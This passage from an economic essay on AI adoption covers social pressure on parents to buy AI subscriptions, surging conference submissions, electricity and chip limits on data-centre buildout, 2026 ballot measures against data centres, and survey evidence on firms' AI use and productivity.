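| User stops alone | needs $55 | needs $47 |
| User stops, and others receive offers to stop | needs $39 | needs $37 |
| Everyone stops: average for users | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Everyone stops: average including non-users | would pay $43 | would pay $9 |

Students who used TikTok wanted an average of $55 to quit while others stayed, but would have paid an average of $24 for everyone to quit. Researchers who asked only the first question would have concluded that TikTok made these students better off. Among users who wished a platform didn't exist, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. The students weren't simply tired of their phones, since only 5% wanted to live in a world without Maps, a non-social app.

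### The same test for AI

Three members of that team and two other researchers looked for a similar trap in AI. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their child, worth $60, if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One participant in 100 received a real prize, which was the subscription if the parent's stated value was higher than a randomly drawn sum of money, and that sum otherwise. Under this rule, parents do best by stating their true value.

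Parents would pay $1.83 more for an AI subscription for each ten-percentage-point rise in the share of other teenagers using AI. As that share rose from 20% to 80%, the amount they would pay rose by about $11, or more than 60%. Some parents also read about a field experiment in which students with unrestricted access to AI later scored nearly 20% lower on a test without it. Those parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills but would still pay about as much for the subscription. They were also more likely to favour a ban. Of these parents, 57% would have preferred that no student could use AI, compared with 44% of parents who had read only about its benefits.

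Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether other teenagers' use affected parents because parents took AI's popularity as a sign of quality. They told some parents that 40% of teenagers used AI and others that 80% did. Each figure was true of a different sample from their earlier surveys. The higher figure didn't significantly change how good parents thought AI was or how many wanted a ban. When the researchers asked parents who wanted a ban why they let their own child use AI, about 20% mentioned falling behind, the most common reason.

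This is the best evidence of positional pressure in AI adoption, but it is weaker than the evidence on social media. The researchers asked parents about a ban with no money at stake, whereas the college students in the social media research put a price on everyone stopping. Only about half of the parents who reached a comprehension question about the payment rule answered it correctly, and the study excluded the rest. Most parents who had read no warning didn't want a ban, so the trap applies to a large minority of parents, and to a majority only after they read bad news about AI.

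The researchers think the same process could lead companies to overinvest in data centres, because each fears being left behind if others invest. BFI's *Social Pressure Drives Parents to Adopt AI that May Harm Students* (2025), a summary from the University of Chicago, repeats the argument. The experiments didn't test it, and companies differ from teenagers in that their competition can benefit customers. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition may force them all to lower their prices, so that customers pay less but no firm is more profitable than before.

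### Twice as many papers for the same conference

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that make progress on important open problems, even for authors who don't understand the problem. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, also rose, from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

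Suppose STOC has room for 200 papers and all submissions have an equal chance. An author who usually submits two can use AI to write four. The table shows how many acceptances she can expect.

| | Others submit as before | Others double |
|---|---|---|
| She submits two | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| She submits four | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A researcher does better submitting four papers than two, whatever the others do. But if everyone doubles their submissions, she gets the same 0.50 acceptances as before for twice as many papers. The extra submissions also create work for people who gain nothing from them. If each paper needs three reviews, each of the 99 programme committee members has to provide or arrange about 50 reviews instead of 24.

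The committee decided against banning AI. It let authors and reviewers use AI if they disclosed it, and made it harder to submit many papers. The STOC call for papers limits each author to five submissions and requires authors to put their names on every paper and post it publicly. An author also has to record a 20 to 30 minute talk for each paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. AI may prepare the slides, but a human author has to give the talk.

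These rules bind all authors because none could solve the problem alone. Anyone who held back would lose places to the others. It is hard to judge how well the rules worked. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules, and it received slightly more than 1,600. The limit of five doesn't stop the author in the example, who submits four. The video requirement may do more, because STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn, and videos were due two weeks after papers.

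The STOC figures show crowding but not why authors submitted more. Some may have felt they had to keep up, and others may have had more results to publish. One author's place at the conference comes at another's expense, but if AI helps authors prove twice as many useful theorems, readers gain even though no author's chances of acceptance have improved. The committee worries that many of the extra papers will be mediocre, or that their authors won't be able to explain them.

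arXiv, the website where researchers post papers before peer review, has also made careless use of AI more costly. Maruccia (2026) reported that it would ban authors for a year if their papers contained clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as a chatbot's offer to make further changes.

### Applicants and students

Job applicants face a similar problem. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a tool on the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com that writes cover letters. Applicants with access to it wrote letters better matched to the job and were more likely to get a reply. But once the tool was available, the link between a well-matched letter and a reply became 51% weaker, and employers relied more on applicants' past reviews. Newcomers without reviews stood to lose the most. Each applicant had a reason to use the tool, but as more people used it, a good letter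 helped less.

Competing with others can also change how people use AI. Petrova (2026), in *Competitive students use ChatGPT to memorize trivia instead of actually learning*, reported on an experiment in which students learned with ChatGPT. Those told to outdo their peers learned less, used shallower strategies and felt more anxious than those told to focus on their own understanding. So the harm that parents fear may come partly from competition and not only from the tool.

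Some of the pressure to use AI may come from overestimating how much other people use it. The Hechinger Report described research in which students said they used AI less than their peers. They may have been hiding their own use, since students in a separate survey said that admitting to it made a person look lazy or unable to work independently. Or they may have overestimated their peers' use because AI is so visible on campus. If parents make the same error, it affects what they buy. At $1.83 for every ten points, a parent who overestimates other teenagers' use by 20 points would pay $3.66 too much. Schools could correct that error by publishing accurate figures.

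### People who adopt without a push

Many people start using AI before anyone asks them to. In Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish surveys, nearly half of the workers whose employers didn't encourage chatbots had used one. In a 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of those who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found that AI spreads from the top down and from the bottom up. Some workers use it at firms that haven't adopted it, and some firms adopt it without their workers using it.

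In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy. Employers' mandates can't explain this, but other kinds of pressure can, since half of the employees also worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI. A worker who secretly uploads a report to a chatbot may do so because they love the tool or because they want to keep up with a colleague who does the same.

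Trials offer clearer evidence that people use AI because it helps them. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave writing tasks to about 450 professionals and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with access took about 40% less time, and independent graders rated their work higher. Two weeks later, they were twice as likely as the others to be using ChatGPT in their jobs. The experimenters had only shown them the tool, so most of this difference probably arose because people found it useful.

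The British government gave Microsoft's Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for three months in late 2024. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, and more than 80% didn't want to give it up. The second finding is more reliable, because people are poor judges of how much time they save.

Customers also keep paying. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who could use less the next month, yet its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026. Accidental renewals can't produce growth like that, but pressure on employees to use AI could contribute to it. In Anthropic's sales figures, a company that ranks employees by how many tokens they use looks the same as a satisfied customer that keeps buying more.

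### How to tell choice from pressure

An employer could adapt the social media experiment when its AI licences come up for renewal. It would offer each employee a choice between keeping the licence or giving it up for a random sum of money, and promise that managers wouldn't see the answers. It would then ask what employees would pay, or need to be paid, for their whole team to lose access, and act on the answers for a few randomly chosen teams.

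| Would give up money to keep own licence | Would pay for the whole team to lose access | Likely reason for using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | It helps |
| Yes | Yes | Fear of falling behind colleagues |
| No, but uses it every week | Either | A target or a manager's wishes |

The employer would also have to keep workloads the same for teams that lost access. Otherwise employees might want to keep AI only because their manager had already raised their targets to match the time it saves.

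Simpler evidence would help too. A company could stop counting tokens in a randomly chosen half of its departments, then compare their AI use and output with the other half's after three months. If use fell and output didn't, the counting had been causing wasteful use. Software companies could publish how many customers choose AI when it is priced separately and the plan without it is equally easy to find.

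The kind of pressure also affects how long demand lasts. An employee who uses AI to meet a target may stop as soon as the employer drops the target. A student who fears falling behind will keep paying, even at a higher price, as long as enough of her classmates use AI (at least 40% in the earlier example). If the share fell below that, she would stop, which would give the next reluctant student a reason to stop too. A lab could therefore sell steadily for years to customers who would have welcomed a ban, and then lose many of them at once.

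## What slows the buildout and the spread of use

Spending on AI can keep leading to more spending only while builders can get power, chips and permission to build, and while customers can use the results. A shortage of any of these could end the buildout, but it could also just postpone a project or move it elsewhere.

### Electricity

Data centres have crowded into Ireland, where they used 5% of the country's electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, and contracts already signed could raise that to 31% by 2034, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). The Irish regulator still allows new data centres, but it requires grid operators to consider whether a site is in a congested part of the network. Developers must also provide generation or storage to match the most power they ask to draw, as well as additional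 renewable supply.

*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares data centres' expected electricity demand in 2030 with each region's generating capacity. The ratio was close to 0.5 in Ireland and above 0.25 in Oregon. At 0.25, a region may need dedicated power lines or extra supply at peak times. Texas and Japan were below 0.10, so they look like good places to build instead. But the study counted only six companies and expected their electricity use to grow by 13% to 17% a year, which seems low when spending has nearly doubled in a year. Texas has also already paused new data-centre connections while it audits its grid, according to *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues).

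Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, modelled how data centres could affect electricity prices in Texas between 2025 and 2031. The wholesale price P settles where demand equals supply:

I × F₁(P) + X × F₂(P) = S

I is the power that ordinary customers would want at the starting price of $30 per megawatt-hour, X is the power that data centres would want at that price, and S is the supply. F₁ and F₂ are the fractions of I and X that the two groups still want at price P. At $50, ordinary customers want 50% of what they wanted at $30, and data centres want 69%. Ordinary demand starts at 55 gigawatts and grows by 3% a year. Data-centre demand starts at 8 gigawatts and grows by 6 gigawatts a year.

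| New power stations | Average price in 2031 |
|---|---|
| None | about $50 |
| Added at roughly the pace of 2015–2025 | about $33 |
| Added at the pace that earns their owner most | $46–49 |

The first figure follows from the model's formulas, and Crosier and colleagues report the other two. An owner who maximizes profit barely improves on building nothing, because each new power station lowers the price of all the electricity the owner already sells. At $48 per megawatt-hour, one more gigawatt would bring in about $48,000 an hour but reduce income from the existing 68 gigawatts by about $30,000. A competitor with no other power stations wouldn't bear that loss.

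The model assumes that one owner has all the power stations and counts only six years of income, and both assumptions discourage building. In a market with many competing companies, $46–49 is probably too high. But $33 may be too low, because buyers of new gas turbines now wait five to seven years for delivery.

Higher electricity prices do little to deter data centre developers. A one-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so a price rise from $30 to $48 per megawatt-hour would cost it about $158 million a year, or about 0.3% of the $50 billion it costs to build. Households have much more reason to complain to politicians, because one that uses a megawatt-hour a month would pay $18 more each month if its supplier passed on the whole increase.

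Electricity prices, after inflation, fell between 2019 and 2024 in the American states where demand grew fastest, according to a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle that Crosier and colleagues cite. Those states could use existing power stations and lines more fully, so more customers shared the fixed costs. That benefit ends once the spare capacity runs out. Marciniak reports that a 2024 study for Virginia's legislature found that data centres were paying their full share of costs, but that future construction and higher energy prices could add $14 to $37 to a typical household's monthly bill.

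Northern Virginia has the largest cluster of data centres in the United States. Its grid operator, PJM, holds auctions in which it pays companies to have generating capacity ready in later years. An independent monitor attributed 40% of the costs of the December 2025 auction to data centres expected to open in 2027 and 2028. PJM then raised its demand forecast for 2028–29 by about 2 gigawatts, but despite high prices, its July 2026 auction attracted only about 0.5 gigawatts of new supply for that year.

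Companies can shorten delays by generating power on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill et al., 2025), xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days and reportedly ran it mainly on gas turbines, many of them believed to lack full permits. But companies that want their own turbines must compete with power companies for them, and people living nearby are exposed to the pollution. On-site power also makes a data centre more expensive and may provoke more opposition.

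### Chips

The memory shortage has mainly made servers more expensive, and Amazon and Microsoft have raised their budgets to cover it. The supply of advanced chips is a harder limit for the frontier labs, because they have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples, as in Epoch AI's example, their share after t years is:

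starting share × (4/3)^t

The five largest labs had about 38% at the end of 2025. If they all grew this fast, they would reach 100% in less than three and a half years. Well before then, the labs would have to grow more slowly or chip production would have to speed up.

Epoch AI estimates that chips have provided about 30% more computing power per dollar each year. Quadrupling chip output every year would therefore require roughly tripling annual spending. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of what the world now produces. Epoch AI thinks growth on that scale is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy.

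Better chips ease the chip limit but don't remove it. Even if spending stopped growing, each year's budget would buy more computing power than the last, and the world's stock of chips would keep growing for years. Labs would also keep finding better algorithms. The limit therefore slows the labs and moves compute away from smaller users, who can't pay as much, but it doesn't stop the buildout.

### Local refusals and the November elections

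Voters in ten American states considered 41 local measures on data centres on November 3, 2026, and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Other counts are higher because they include measures from earlier in the year or define them more broadly. Ohio had 21 of the 41. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that five Ohio communities approved outright bans and four others banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. The 25-megawatt limit allows a small data centre but excludes a one-gigawatt AI site, which would need 40 times as much power.

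These votes cover only a small part of the country. Slade and colleagues count about 266,000 people who voted on local moratoriums, 77% of whom supported restrictions. A developer refused in one town can try another, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. According to the National Law Review, approved sites are becoming more valuable because they face less new competition. Local bans could therefore raise the profits of companies that have already built.

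Companies will struggle more to find another site if whole states refuse data centres. In an August survey by Heatmap, 75% of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026). Texas matters most because it has about 100 gigawatts of planned capacity, more than the next two states combined. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called during her campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a state tax exemption for data centres that will soon cost an estimated $3.3 billion. Losing the exemption would make building in Texas more expensive, while a long moratorium would force companies to wait or leave.

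Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Slade and colleagues, of the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, counted at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had supported a national moratorium, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. A nationwide poll cited in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) found that more than half of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor. But according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

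Transformer's view is easier to defend on this evidence. Democrats did well in general, so many supporters of a moratorium would have won anyway. Voters also often call an issue important when a pollster asks about it. A better test would compare Democrats who supported a moratorium with Democrats in similar districts who didn't. Politicians may still act on the belief that their opponents lost seats over data centres, even if it is wrong. A national moratorium would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, so states are likely to act first.

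### How many firms use AI

The U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In late 2025 it broadened the question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, and the share answering yes rose from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). Under the new wording, the share stayed between 17% and 20% from December to May (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

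Use has grown since then, especially at large firms. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) averages the six surveys up to early October and reports that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, up from about 30% in February. Among firms with one to four employees, the share was 23.3%. The Bureau has since replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, to follow Trump's order, so later figures may be harder to compare with earlier ones.

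Other surveys give much higher figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put use at 88% of surveyed organisations in 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% said their firm used some form of AI. The Census Bureau counts every business equally, whatever its size, and most businesses are small. When Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by their number of employees, the Census figure rose from 18% to 32%. Only about 10% of the businesses contacted responded, so even the official estimate is uncertain.

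Most users also do fairly little with AI. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through the bank's training programme. Of these owners, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

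Spending is even more concentrated. Ramp, a business payments company, tracks AI spending at more than 85,000 American firms. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the median firm spent $16.32 per employee, while the top 1% spent about $10,200. Kharazian estimates that this 1% accounts for about 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. A lab's revenue can therefore grow quickly while most businesses hardly change how they work.

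### Effects on productivity and jobs

Tests of individual tasks have found large productivity gains, but most executives have yet to see any at their firms. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant increased the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15%, with the least experienced agents improving most, according to Marciniak. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity in the previous three years, @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reported. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

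Both results can be right. If AI cuts writing time by 40%, writing takes up a tenth of the working week, and half the staff use AI, the firm saves 2% of its working time. But if employees spend that time on longer breaks, output doesn't rise. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, so their answers provide little evidence about the agents released since.

More than 90% of the executives reported no effect on employment either. The Census Bureau asked businesses a similar question between November 2025 and February 2026, and 2.3% said AI had increased their total employment in the previous six months, while 2.0% said it had reduced it. These percentages include firms that don't use AI, so if only AI users reported a change, the combined 4.3% would be about a quarter of them. But two years earlier, 5.4% of businesses reported a change when only about 5% used AI, so some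 of the answers must be mistakes or reflect other firms' use of AI.

*Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) linked the spending of more than 21,000 American firms to their workforce records and found that firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10%. AI may have helped them grow, but firms that are already growing also tend to buy more software. Bonney and colleagues found that using AI in more business functions was associated with falling employment, after accounting for how workers used it in their tasks. Neither result settles whether AI creates or destroys jobs overall. Averages can also hide losses in a few occupations, and Marciniak cites research showing that freelancers whose work AI could do lost jobs and income.

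### Why work changes slowly

Installing an AI system that drafts decisions on insurance claims can take an afternoon. But the insurer remains responsible for wrongful refusals, so a person checks each draft. If deciding a claim used to take 30 minutes and checking a draft takes 20, the insurer saves a third of the time. Checking only one claim in ten would save more than 90%, but the insurer first needs evidence that serious mistakes are rare.

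If a system handles n cases without a serious mistake, an insurer can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious mistakes is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a serious mistake. An office that handles 60 claims a week would need 50 weeks. If the lab replaces the model after two months, the office may have to start again, so more frequent releases can slow adoption.

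Lack of trust is only one cause of delay. An insurer, for example, also has to decide which records an AI system may read, who is responsible for its mistakes, and what employees will do with the time they save. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that 47% of workers at American small businesses named privacy or security as a barrier to using AI, and 41% said it was unclear how AI applied to their business. Only about one in ten had been offered formal training.

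### Agents and cheaper models

Agents might shorten these delays by working with the software a firm already has and taking on whole jobs. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for evidence of this in Ramp's records. Unsupervised agents can work through weekends, so if they did a growing share of the work, AI use should spread more evenly over the week. A perfectly even spread would put 14.3% of weekly tokens on Sunday. Sunday's share instead fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

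This is good evidence that most business use still follows people's working hours, but it doesn't show that agents are failing. An agent that answers customers' questions is busiest when customers are asking them, and an agent that a programmer starts on Monday may finish the same day. Unsupervised use could also be growing quickly, but more slowly than supervised use. Customer support's share of the AI spending that Ramp could classify rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, so agents may be starting to spread beyond programming.

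Cheaper models have increased use much more than spending. In October the average price that Ramp's customers paid per token fell by 21% and their total AI spending rose by 1.65%, which implies they used about 29% more tokens. If the price cut caused all of that increase, the elasticity of demand was about 1.07, barely enough to keep revenue from falling. Some firms have also made cheaper models the default for their employees, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026).

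Wiesner and colleagues expect demand for computing to be much harder to satisfy. Between 2010 and 2018, data centres did 550% more computing but used only about 6% more electricity, because efficiency improved and demand for each service eventually levelled off. But reasoning models can keep improving their answers with more computing, so Wiesner and colleagues expect users to use any efficiency gains to tackle harder problems. This is truer of the labs' own research than of an office content with a cheap model.

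### Is use catching up with capacity?

High rents for old chips suggest that existing chips are in heavy use. The gap is between how fast companies add computing power and how fast organisations find paid work for it. The table converts the available figures to monthly growth.

| Measure | Growth per month |
|---|---|
| World's AI computing power, if it triples in a year | about 10% |
| Tokens used by Ramp's customers, October 2026 | about 29% |
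| AI spending by Ramp's customers, October 2026 | 1.65% |
| Share of large American firms using AI, February to October 2026 | about 4% |

AI use is catching up with the buildout in tokens but falling behind in spending and the number of firms using it. Part of the increase in tokens comes from cheaper models that need less computing per token. One month's figures can mislead, and pessimists have been wrong about adoption before. In November 2025, the Mint article *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* called demand "surprisingly flimsy" after Census figures showed AI use falling at the largest firms. Over the next year, Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about 12-fold, largely because firms that already used AI bought much more of it.
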